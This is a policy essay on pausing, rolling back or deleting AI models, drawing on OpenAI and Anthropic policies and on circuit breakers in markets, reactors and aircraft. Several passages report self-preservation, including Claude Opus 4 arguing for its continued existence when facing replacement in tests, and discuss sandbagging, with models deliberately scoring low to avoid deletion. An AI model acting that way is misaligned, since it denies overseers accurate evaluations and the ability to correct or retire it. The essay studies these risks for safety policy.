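OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the document dates from 2023 and that models were now reaching thresholds that were only hypothetical then. OpenAI wants the new version to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. The July break-in is a good reason to do this, since it happened during an internal test and involved models that OpenAI had not rated Critical.

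In November OpenAI published more of its new approach. It now has separate safeguards for research, internal use and outside release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Models train without an internet connection, and the system automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research work, OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These measures are faster and more specific than the halt clause, but they respond to a model's actions or a human command, not to an evaluation result.

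OpenAI does not appear to have published the revised framework by early December, so it is unclear whether the revision will keep the halt clause. The clause's legal force is also uncertain. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law, and applies only the relevant parts of the framework in its separate legal compliance document.

Even if OpenAI keeps the present wording, the clause may have little effect when the next model reaches Critical in cybersecurity. The halt lasts only until the company has specified suitable safeguards, and OpenAI can say that it did so for Astra. It would still have to show that those safeguards were strong enough for a more capable model, but its own advisers and executives would judge that. The equivalent clauses for biology and AI self-improvement are untested because OpenAI has not yet rated any model Critical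 in either area.

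## Why rollback and deletion differ from a pause

OpenAI could resume work on Astra within weeks because the pause left the model intact. If the company had deleted the weights on 7 August, when it could not rule out Critical hacking ability, it would have had to retrain the model to find out whether the worry was justified.

Both sides of the debate appeal to irreversibility. Nobody can undo the release of an engineered virus, which is a strong reason to act before the evidence is complete. But deleting a model is also irreversible, which is a reason to wait for better evidence before doing it. These arguments conflict only if deletion is the only way to act early. A developer that pauses has already reduced the risk and can still delete the model later.

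### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Arrow and Fisher formalised this reasoning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which studied decisions about developing natural areas when nobody knows how much people will value them in future. A government that preserves a valley can still build there if it later learns that few people care about it, but it cannot restore the valley after building. Preservation therefore has an extra value, even to someone who does not mind risk, as long as the government will learn something by waiting. The OECD describes this "quasi-option value", often just called option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

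Suppose releasing a model would do 100 units of good if it is safe and 400 units of harm if it is dangerous, and there is a 30 percent chance that it is dangerous. The developer can release it now, delete it, or pause, at a loss of 5 units, to find out whether it is safe. After the pause, the developer would release a safe model and withhold a dangerous one.

| Choice | Result if safe (70 percent) | Result if dangerous (30 percent) | Expected value |
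|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −400 | −50 |
| Delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pause, then decide | 95 | −5 | 65 |

The pause is better than both deletion and immediate release because the developer avoids the loss of 400 and keeps the 70 percent chance of a useful model. Someone who considered only deletion and immediate release would delete the model, since deletion is the better of those two. Deletion is better than the pause only if keeping a locked copy has an expected loss above 65.

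Before counting theft, the pause is worth 65. If a thief with a dangerous model would also do 400 of damage, the expected loss from theft is 120 (30 percent of 400) multiplied by the chance of theft, so deletion is better only if that chance is above 54 percent. If a dangerous model would do 4,000 of damage, deletion is better once the chance of theft is above 5.4 percent. The pause is still worth 65 before counting theft in this case, because the developer never releases the dangerous model. The worse the possible harm, the more the case for a pause depends on good security.

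The example also assumes that investigation during the pause settles whether the model is dangerous, but real investigations often don't. Suppose the investigators clear every safe model but catch only 90 percent of dangerous ones. The value of the pause falls from 65 to 53, which is still far better than deletion. If they caught fewer than about 46 percent, the investigation would not be worth doing. This matters for biology tests, where months of study may leave the developer almost as unsure as before. A pause can still be worthwhile if the developer uses it to build safeguards. If safeguards would make even the dangerous model worth 60, the pause would be worth 83.

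Waiting also causes irreversible losses. A developer cannot recover a lead it loses during a pause, and patients cannot get back the months a treatment was delayed. These losses should be counted in the 5 for the pause, which would have to rise to 70 in the original example before pausing was no better than deletion.

### What a rollback requires

A developer can roll a model back quickly only if it has stored an older version and has enough computers ready to run it. The older version must also lack the dangerous ability. If outsiders discover prompts that make the newest model dangerous, the same prompts may work on its predecessor, and the developer may have to go back several versions or withdraw the model.

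Customers also have to be ready for a rollback. A company may have built its product around a feature the older model lacks, such as the ability to use a particular tool or read very long documents. The instructions it wrote for the newer model may also work badly with the older one. Customers could avoid some of this disruption by regularly testing their software with the version they would fall back on. Organisations such as hospitals may also need a way to work without the model.

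OpenAI carried out a rollback under fairly easy conditions in April 2025. An updated version of GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

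Some users therefore had the update for about five days, even though OpenAI controlled every copy and still had the earlier version. The quick change to the instructions limited the damage while staff prepared the rollback. A developer worried about a dangerous ability could similarly block certain subjects first and then replace the model.

No capability evaluation prompted this rollback. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, its other behavioural tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

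A rule that blocked only models with bad test scores would also have let the update through. The case therefore gives some support to people who want developers to have discretion, but OpenAI had discretion and still made the wrong decision. It has since promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.

The rollback could not undo what had already happened. According to OpenAI, the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and some people may have acted on what they read. Rolling back a model with a dangerous capability would have the same limit. Criminals could keep attack code the model had written for them, a rival could keep a model trained on the withdrawn model's answers, and a company that had used the withdrawn model in its own research would still have the results.

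### Published and stolen copies

A developer that publishes its weights cannot roll them back. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of the language model WizardLM 2, then took them down a few hours later because the researchers had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. The news site concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet.

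Microsoft tried to withdraw a model because a test for offensive language had been skipped, so the failure probably did little harm. The withdrawal would have failed in the same way if the test had concerned biological weapons. Hosting sites can delete the copies they find, which makes a model harder for casual users to get, but a determined group needs only one download. O'Brien and colleagues, who recommend that developers prepare ways to restrict models already in use, describe such restrictions as "largely unenforceable" for open-source models.

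For models whose weights will be published, a trigger has to work before publication. Publishing the weights is like building in the valley in Arrow and Fisher's example, because the developer cannot withdraw the model in response to what it learns later. Users may find better ways of drawing out the model's abilities, so the developer needs a wider margin of safety than it would for a model it can withdraw. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, the developer can mostly just warn people and help them defend themselves.

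Theft creates the same problem, except that the developer may not know it has happened. Deleting the developer's own copy would not remove the stolen one, and the developer would lose its best way to find out what the stolen model can do and help potential victims prepare.

### The case for deletion

The best reason to delete a model is that someone might steal it later. A developer can cut the model off from users and the internet, but the developer must still guard the weights for as long as they exist, while hackers get better at stealing them. The company may also go bankrupt or change owners, and the new owners may care less about security.

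Employees can misuse a stored model too, and preventing this would be hard. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends that all developers of models that could automate AI research be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. The restrictions would probably have to cover everyone up to the chief executive. No company has shown that it can meet this recommendation.

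Deletion also protects the developer from its own later decisions. A company might sincerely intend to keep a model locked away, then release it two years later because a rival has launched something similar or because money is short. This is the problem of time inconsistency again. Deletion is an unusually strong commitment because the company cannot reverse it with a new policy.

Suppose the model that would do 400 of damage if dangerous has a 20 percent chance of each of three events: theft, misuse by an insider and reckless release. If these events are independent, the probability of at least one is about 49 percent. The expected loss is then about 59, just below the 65 that would justify deletion. If the damage were 4,000, the expected loss would be nearly 590 and the developer should delete the model.

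But a developer can reduce all three risks without deleting anything. It could encrypt the weights, store them offline and split the key among five people at different organisations, so that any three of them, but no fewer, could unlock the weights. A thief who took the encrypted file could not run the model. An insider would need accomplices, and a new chief executive could not release the model alone. This would slow research on the model, and the key holders could still make a bad decision together. However, it would bring the risks closer to what they would be after deletion, while keeping the model available if it was needed.

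### What deletion destroys and what it leaves

A developer that deletes a model can no longer check whether the test result was right. If companies deleted every model that failed a test, they would also lose the best material for finding out how often the tests raise false alarms, which would hurt later decisions about other models.

Deletion would also deprive safety researchers of the most realistic subject on which to test filters, monitoring and methods for removing a dangerous ability. After an accident, investigators may need to run the model to find out why it behaved as it did. The developer could keep test results, conversation records and notes on training, but these would not let anyone test how the model responds to new questions.

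Deletion may also encourage sandbagging. If high scores led automatically to deletion, a model inclined to protect itself would have a reason to score low. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 showed some of this inclination in fictional test scenarios, where it argued for its continued existence when faced with replacement. It strongly preferred ethical ways of doing this, but sometimes behaved in a misaligned way when the scenario left it no other option. These scenarios did not test whether a model would fail an evaluation on purpose to avoid deletion, so the link to sandbagging is still speculative.

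After deletion, the people who built the model would still know how they did it. They would normally still have the training data and code, and could make a similar model for the price of another training run. That price tends to fall as techniques improve. Without a promise not to retrain, deletion therefore only delays the creation of a similar model.

Anthropic recognised in version 2.2 of its policy that a developer could delete a dangerous model and then train another like it. It said that if it could not secure a model to the required standard, it would not train another of comparable or greater ability. It planned to track the abilities of new models early in training and to pause if one caught up with the model it could not secure. This rule would have done more than the deletion itself to prevent the danger from returning.

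Deletion would also be hard for outsiders to verify. A widely used model may have copies in several data centres, in backups and with cloud partners. An inspector can confirm that a particular file is gone, but it is much harder to confirm that no other copy exists. A pause is easier to prove, because the company can show the inspector a locked model and let them come back to check.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

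In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of every model it used significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the company wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", which is close to economists' argument for option value.

Anthropic described four downsides to the ordinary retirement of old models. Some models had taken harmful actions in tests when facing replacement, and Anthropic hoped a less final form of retirement would make this less likely. Some users value particular models even after better ones appear. Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones. Models might also have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative of the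 four.

Storing weights is much cheaper than offering a model to the public, because the cost of public access grows roughly in line with the number of models. Anthropic has usually retired models for this reason, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that the company kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying subscribers after retiring it on 5 January 2026. Anthropic has not promised to do the same for other models.

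The promise has limits. Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have, allows for deletion "in extreme cases", such as when the law requires it. The promise also doesn't cover models that haven't been released or used much within the company, so Anthropic would be free to delete a model that alarmed its testers during training.

For about three months, two of Anthropic's published commitments could have conflicted. Version 2.2 of its safety policy, in force until February 2026, called for deletion as a last resort, even for released models, and the preservation promise did not mention this exception. The version of the policy that took effect in July has no deletion clause.

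### Deletion orders against companies

Governments have ordered companies to delete models, but for reasons other than dangerous capabilities. The best-known case involved Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, alleged that the company had told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned it on. In fact, the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. The agency also alleged that Everalbum had promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts but had kept them.

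Under a settlement completed in May 2021, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos and videos. The order covered any model developed "in whole or in part" with the biometric information Everalbum had collected through the app. The Washington Legal Foundation (2021), a legal advocacy group, wrote that this appeared to be the first FTC settlement to require the deletion of intellectual property built with improperly obtained data.

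The order to delete Everalbum's facial recognition system was meant to stop the company from profiting from its conduct. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy group, quotes Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, as saying that Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The order did not depend on whether the system was dangerous or worked well.

This makes Everalbum a weak precedent for deleting a model because of its abilities. The FTC needed to know where the training data came from, which can often be established from records, whereas an evaluator has to estimate what someone might do with a model in future. Retraining would also have a different effect. Everalbum could have corrected the original wrong by training a new system on photos that people had agreed to share, but a developer that retrained a model with the same dangerous ability would bring back the danger.

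The Everalbum case shows that a US agency can make a company destroy a trained model, but the order took months of legal work. The FTC announced its complaint in January, considered public comments and then voted four to zero to complete the settlement. Nobody had set a test score in advance that would require Everalbum to delete the model.

### Should a test result alone ever lead to deletion?

No proposal with serious backing appears to call for deletion because of an evaluation result alone. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came closest, but deletion could follow only if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, could not put the required security in place at once, and could not find an equally good temporary measure, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. The company expected that it would rarely have to go beyond such temporary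 measures.

Other suggestions have similar conditions. Karnofsky's 2024 rule against storing a dangerous model applied only if the developer could not secure it. The commentary that treats OpenAI's Critical level as a reason to delete a model recommends deletion only if necessary. In each case, the test result is a reason to examine the alternatives, and the developer deletes the model only if they fail.

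The choice between deleting a model and locking it away depends partly on how likely the model is to be dangerous, but mostly on how likely someone is to steal or misuse the locked copy. Capability evaluations don't measure the risk of theft or misuse, so a developer considering deletion would need a separate assessment of its own security, preferably by outsiders. It should also be confident that it can delete every copy, and be willing to promise not to train a replacement until it can protect one.

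Only during an attack might there be no time for people to review a deletion first. If intruders were copying a dangerous model's weights, a company might want software to erase the weights within seconds. The intrusion would then trigger the deletion, and the company would use the earlier test result only to decide which models need this protection. To guard against sabotage, the company could keep an encrypted copy offline and erase only the copies that intruders could reach. It could then restore the model if the alarm turned out to be false.

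## Automatic stops in markets, reactors and aircraft

Software that erased a model's weights during a break-in would have to act before anyone could review the decision. Stock exchanges and nuclear plants have faced the same constraint for decades. They rely on circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system when a measurement passes a preset limit. Some of these stops have worked well and others have made things worse, and comparing them helps show whether an AI evaluation could do the same job.

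### How US exchanges arrived at 7, 13 and 20 percent

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6 percent. A year later US exchanges adopted rules that would stop trading for an hour if the index fell 250 points in a day (12 percent at the time), and for two hours if it fell 400 points (19 percent). The exchanges wanted to give traders time to absorb the news instead of selling in a panic.

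The index then rose, so the same number of points became a smaller percentage fall. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advice from trading firms, describes how the exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points in January 1997, but the index kept climbing. When the breaker first stopped trading, on 27 October 1997, the Dow was down only 4.54 percent, a level it had reached on 11 earlier days since 1945. Prices dropped again after the half-hour halt, and the second limit closed the market for the day with the Dow down 7.2 percent. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.

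In 1998 the exchanges replaced points with percentages and set the limits at 10, 20 and 30 percent. These limits looked too wide after 6 May 2010, when the Dow dropped about 9 percent and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. Under the current rules, which the SEC approved in 2012, a fall of 7 percent in the broader S&P 500 index stops trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the rest of the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can happen after 3:25 p.m.

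A capability threshold tied to a fixed test score can go out of date, as the exchanges' limits in points did. The exchanges solved this by measuring each fall against the previous day's close, but evaluators have no obvious equivalent baseline. AI developers could more easily copy how the exchanges revised their limits. The exchanges raised and lowered them as evidence came in, and needed the SEC's approval for each change.

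### Four halts in March 2020

The 7 percent limit stopped trading four times in ten days at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9:34:13 | −8.0 percent | −7.6 percent |
| 12 | 9:35:44 | −9.6 percent | −9.5 percent |
| 16 | 9:30:01 | −12.2 percent | −12 percent |
| 18 | 12:56:17 | −9.8 percent | −5.2 percent |

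Software compared the index with the three limits every second. When the index crossed the first limit, the software alerted the exchanges, which halted more than 9,000 stocks. Nobody had to decide whether the fall was serious enough to halt trading, even on 16 March, when the index crossed the limit one second after the market opened. On all four days, every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt.

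It is less clear whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they appeared to calm the market without causing harm, because price quotes swung less after trading resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, also found that selling pressure eased after the halts. Both groups have an interest in defending a mechanism that exchanges run, and extreme swings often subside on their own. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, an academic study, found that prices became more volatile immediately after reopening, but trading volume rose and buyers returned to the stocks that had fallen most.

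Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, doubts that the halts were necessary. He told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that he saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the limit. He thought investors were reacting to very bad news and the market would probably have been fine without a halt.

Nobody can rerun 9 March 2020 without the trading halt to find out who is right. An AI developer would have the same problem after a pause. If no disaster followed, supporters could credit the pause, and critics could say the model was never dangerous.

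A halt also doesn't remove the reasons for selling. South Korea's exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when its main index falls 8 percent, and did so on 28 July 2026 during a sell-off in technology shares. The index has to stay below the limit for more than a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), so a momentary dip cannot cause a halt. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the index fell more than 8 percent again the next day, triggering another halt. Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) reports a further halt in October.

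### China's four-day experiment

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016, after a turbulent year for its stock markets. If the CSI 300 index of mainland shares rose or fell 5 percent, trading would stop for 15 minutes, and if the move reached 7 percent, trading would stop for the rest of the day.

The breaker stopped trading on its first day in use, 4 January. The index was down 5 percent by 13:12, according to HKEX's *Notification on Circuit Breaker Announcement* (2016), and trading in Shanghai stopped until 13:27. Soon after trading resumed, the index reached the second limit and the market closed about an hour and a half early.

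On 7 January the index hit the first limit at about 9:42. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and the index reached the second limit in only two minutes. HKEX gave the time of the closure as 9:58, less than half an hour after the market opened. In a newspaper report the next day, 唐 (2016) explained that some trades still went through while computers calculated the index and processed the halts. As a result, the index was down 5.38 percent at the first halt and 7.21 percent at the second.

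That evening the exchanges suspended the breaker. China's securities regulator said some investors had traded early as the index neared a limit, which made the index fall faster, and that the breaker was doing more harm than good (Kankanews, 2016). Fang Xinghai, the regulator's vice chairman, later told CNN the breaker was "not an appropriate policy", according to Shine's *CSRC admits circuit breaker a mistake*. He pointed out that small investors dominate the Chinese market and that fears about the currency were already pushing people to sell.

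The breaker was only one reason for the fall. A ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire, and economic data had been disappointing. But the breaker's design made the fall worse, because the two limits were so close together that after the first halt, investors knew another small drop would leave them unable to sell until the next day. Chen thinks a limit should be wider in a market whose prices normally move more, and China chose a narrower one than the United States. The study *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information.

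### Do halts attract the falls that trigger them?

Economists call the rush to trade before a halt the "magnet effect". Suppose an investor needs to sell shares this afternoon to repay a loan. If the market is already down 6 percent, waiting is risky because trading might stop, so the investor sells now at a lower price. If enough people do the same, their selling causes the halt.

The best evidence for this comes from *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024). They built a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker, then tested its predictions on trades in S&P 500 futures (contracts that track the index) between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached the limit, trading increased and prices became more volatile, and volatility rose more steeply close to the limit. This method has the advantage of not depending on actual halts, which are very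 rare.

*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020), a study of the Chinese breaker, looked at a small group of stocks that rose to their individual daily price ceilings during the collapse. By one measure, the ceiling's pull on prices was six times as strong when the market index came within 3 percent of the breaker's limit.

Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found the opposite in Europe. Across 3,271 short interruptions in the trading of individual securities, trading slowed as prices neared the limit, and falling prices even tended to recover slightly. The World Federation of Exchanges likewise found that traders held back just before the American halts of March 2020.

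The MWCB Working Group also argues against a magnet effect at 7 and 13 percent. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell 6.07 percent without reaching 7 percent, and after the halts on other days it stopped falling at several different levels. This evidence is weak because it covers only five days and shows little about how people traded in the minutes before each halt.

Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, report that more studies of stocks find the effect than don't, while the evidence from futures is mostly against it. They consider the question unsettled, mainly because researchers cannot observe how the same market would have behaved without a limit. A crashing market will approach its limit quickly even if the limit isn't drawing prices toward it. Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement, since investors have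 less to fear from a halt of a few minutes than from a closure until the next day.

AI developers could face a similar temptation. A company that expects next month's evaluation to trigger a long pause has a reason to release the model this month. Unless a rule forbids release until the evaluation is complete, the threat of a severe response could speed up the releases that most need checking.

### Knight Capital had limits but no stop

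The broker Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a computer kept sending orders for 45 minutes. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

Knight was installing new software on eight servers, and a technician missed one. That server still had an old program that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The program split large orders into small ones and was supposed to stop once it had filled the large order. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted completed trades and had not tested the program again. The new software reused the signal that had once switched the old program on, so when customers' orders arrived, the missed server began trading and kept going because it could not detect when an order was filled.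 It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old program by name, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Senior staff saw the account growing, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

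Knight's limit worked like an advisory result, because people had to notice that the account had passed it, understand what this meant and decide what to do. Meanwhile, the firm was losing about $10 million a minute. Stopping the system would have cost little by comparison, since Knight had only 212 customer orders to fill by other means.

Staff also made the problem worse while trying to fix it, by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old program on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. An automatic stop would have let staff look for the cause after the losses had ended.

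This is strong evidence for automatic stops when damage builds up within minutes. It is less relevant to a capability evaluation, where a developer usually has days to respond, but it applies to AI agents that are already running.

### How a reactor shuts itself down

A nuclear reactor makes heat through a chain reaction, in which neutrons split uranium atoms and release more neutrons. To stop the reaction quickly, the plant inserts control rods that absorb neutrons. Engineers call this a scram or a trip. Instruments continuously measure quantities such as the number of neutrons, pressure and temperature, and the reactor trips when one passes its limit.

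In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the electricity fails, the magnets release them and they fall into the core within seconds, shutting down the reactor. Designers chose in advance to have a power failure cause a needless shutdown rather than prevent a necessary one.

An AI developer could apply the same principle by making permission to train a model expire unless testers renew it. Training would then stop if an evaluation was late or incomplete. Most company policies instead let training continue unless someone reaches a worrying conclusion.

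A reactor still needs cooling after a trip. The fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay, at first about 6 or 7 percent of full power, and will melt if nothing removes that heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The tsunami then flooded most of the backup generators, the cooling systems failed and three cores melted.

### Why sensors vote

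A reactor with one sensor would trip whenever that sensor wrongly read high, and would fail to trip whenever it wrongly read low. Plants therefore measure each important quantity with several sensors and combine the readings, for example by tripping when two out of three are too high.

Suppose that each of three sensors is wrong 1 percent of the time, whether conditions are safe or dangerous, and that their errors are independent. The chance that two particular sensors are wrong and the third is right is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.000099. There are three such pairs, so the chance that exactly two sensors are wrong is 0.000297. Adding the one-in-a-million chance that all three are wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is 0.000298, or about 0.03 percent.

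| The reactor trips if | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three sensors calls for it | 2.97 percent | 0.0001 percent |
| At least two call for it | 0.03 percent | 0.03 percent |
| All three call for it | 0.0001 percent | 2.97 percent |

Requiring two votes makes both errors about 30 times rarer than with a single sensor. Each of the other rules almost eliminates one error but nearly triples the other. If a miss were far worse than a false alarm, tripping on any one sensor could still be the best choice.

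These figures depend heavily on the sensors failing independently. Suppose a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a fault that affects all three, such as calibration with the same faulty tool. All three are wrong together 0.1 percent of the time, and voting cannot correct those errors. The error rate for the two-of-three rule rises to about 0.12 percent, four times the original figure. If half the errors are shared, it rises to about 0.51 percent. Adding more sensors of the same kind would not remove the shared errors.

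In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa flight from Bilbao to Munich froze in almost the same position. These sensors measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers used the readings from the two that agreed and rejected the third, which was correct. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet, and the crew had to switch off some of the units supplying the data to regain normal control.

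Reactor designers guard against shared faults by measuring different quantities with different kinds of instrument. An AI developer could similarly combine written tests, experiments with human users and evidence from outside testers. But all of these examine the same model, which, unlike a reactor, could distort the measurements by deliberately underperforming. The results could then all be too low.

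### When operators overruled the safety systems

At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the automatic systems did most of what they should have done. On 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and pressure rose in the reactor. A relief valve opened and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve then stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room appeared to show that the valve had closed, but it indicated only that the system had sent the command to close it.

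Emergency pumps started automatically and began to replace the water. A few minutes later the operators sharply reduced the flow, because one instrument suggested that the system had too much water and they had been trained to avoid overfilling it. In fact the core was losing its cooling. No one closed off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The operators took safety seriously, but they relied on misleading indirect measurements and overrode a system that had responded correctly. The US nuclear regulator afterwards told operators of similar plants to keep emergency cooling running until they had met set conditions, such as water temperatures at least 50 degrees Fahrenheit below boiling. A similar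 rule could require a supervisor to meet set conditions before lifting an AI pause, rather than act on a general belief that the alarm was mistaken.

Chernobyl is a complicated case of human error. On 26 April 1986, operators of the plant's fourth reactor were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. They had disabled several protections, including one that would have shut down the reactor when the turbines stopped. They had also withdrawn nearly all the control rods to keep the reactor running at low power, which left it unstable.

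The operators then pressed the emergency shutdown button. Each control rod had a length of graphite attached below its neutron-absorbing section. As the rods moved down from their highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the shutdown at first sped up the reaction there. Power surged and the reactor exploded within seconds.

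Engineers had seen this effect at another Soviet plant in 1983, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl or properly explained the danger to the operators. The stop was dangerous in the kind of abnormal state in which people were most likely to need it. In 1992 the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their account of the accident to put much more of the blame on the reactor's design.

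Stopping an AI system can also have side effects. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave them unusable. Developers therefore need to test automatic stops on systems that are busy or already malfunctioning, as well as on idle ones.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX an automatic system called MCAS because the aircraft's new engines changed how it handled at steep angles. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Like an automatic trigger, it gave a fixed response to a reading above a limit without a new decision, though it did not stop anything.

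The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On 29 October 2018 the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots raised it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after another false reading set off MCAS. The two accidents killed 346 people.

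An override helps only if people know about it and can still use it in the conditions that made it necessary. Pilots could override MCAS by cutting power to the motor that moved the tail. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the manual that pilots used before the first crash, and the Lion Air crew had to work out what was happening amid several other warnings. The Ethiopian crew did cut the power but then could not move the tail by hand at the aircraft's high speed. MCAS acted again after they restored the power.

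Boeing changed MCAS before regulators let the aircraft fly again. It now compares the readings from both sensors and does nothing if they differ by more than a few degrees, because the difference doesn't show which sensor is wrong. It also acts only once each time the sensors report too steep an angle, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the controls.

Leaving MCAS off when its sensors disagree is sensible because pilots can normally fly the aircraft without it. If two AI evaluations disagree about whether a model is dangerous, carrying on would be a much riskier default. A short pause is closer to handing control back to the pilots, because it leaves people free to choose any other response.

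### How capability evaluations compare

Automatic stops work best when the system can measure the right quantity directly and quickly. An exchange can track its index second by second, and a reactor's instruments count neutrons in or near the core. Even so, Chen thinks regulators should look for signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on prices alone. A capability evaluation is slower and less direct, since it takes days or weeks and measures performance on tasks that only resemble an attack. The delay matters less than it would in a reactor, because a model's abilities do not usually double in seconds. Measuring the danger indirectly is a more serious problem. At Three Mile Island and on the 737 MAX, one misleading reading was enough to produce the wrong response.

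Some AI stops come much closer to this ideal. OpenAI has a system that ends a training job when a model reaches the internet. This trigger is a good candidate for an automatic stop because it is a yes-or-no event, but it cannot replace an evaluation, because a model could have a dangerous ability without ever reaching the internet.

A stop also needs to lead to a known safe state. For a market, this is a closed exchange, although investors who cannot sell still bear the risk of bad news. An aircraft in flight has no such state. A paused AI model is more like a reactor after an emergency shutdown. It can do little harm while it is locked away, but guards must keep protecting the weights, just as pumps must keep cooling the fuel. If hospitals or network defenders depend on the model, stopping it can also put people at risk. A safe state is easiest to find during training, before anyone relies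 on the model.

Under the cost rule for evaluation errors, the less a needless stop costs, the weaker the evidence that can justify one. A false alarm can be more expensive for an AI developer than for a reactor operator, mainly because the pause can last longer. A needless shutdown of a 1,000-megawatt reactor loses about $1 million in electricity sales a day if power sells for $40 a megawatt-hour. A pause might cost an AI developer $100 million a month, or about $3.3 million a day. But plant engineers can often find a faulty sensor and restart within days, while evaluators may still be arguing about a biology result after several months.

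US exchanges reserve their longest halt for the most extreme falls. A 7 percent drop halts trading for 15 minutes, while a 20 percent drop closes the market for the day. In China, the thresholds for the same two responses were only two percentage points apart. A developer that copied the American pattern would respond to a doubtful result with a short halt, and would require much stronger evidence before withdrawing a model for months.

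The voting arithmetic depends on independent measurements, which are hard to obtain for AI. Two companies can write separate biology tests and still use the same textbooks, few experts and multiple-choice format. Plant engineers can check a pressure sensor against a known pressure, but without models known to be dangerous, evaluators can't easily measure how often their tests fail together.

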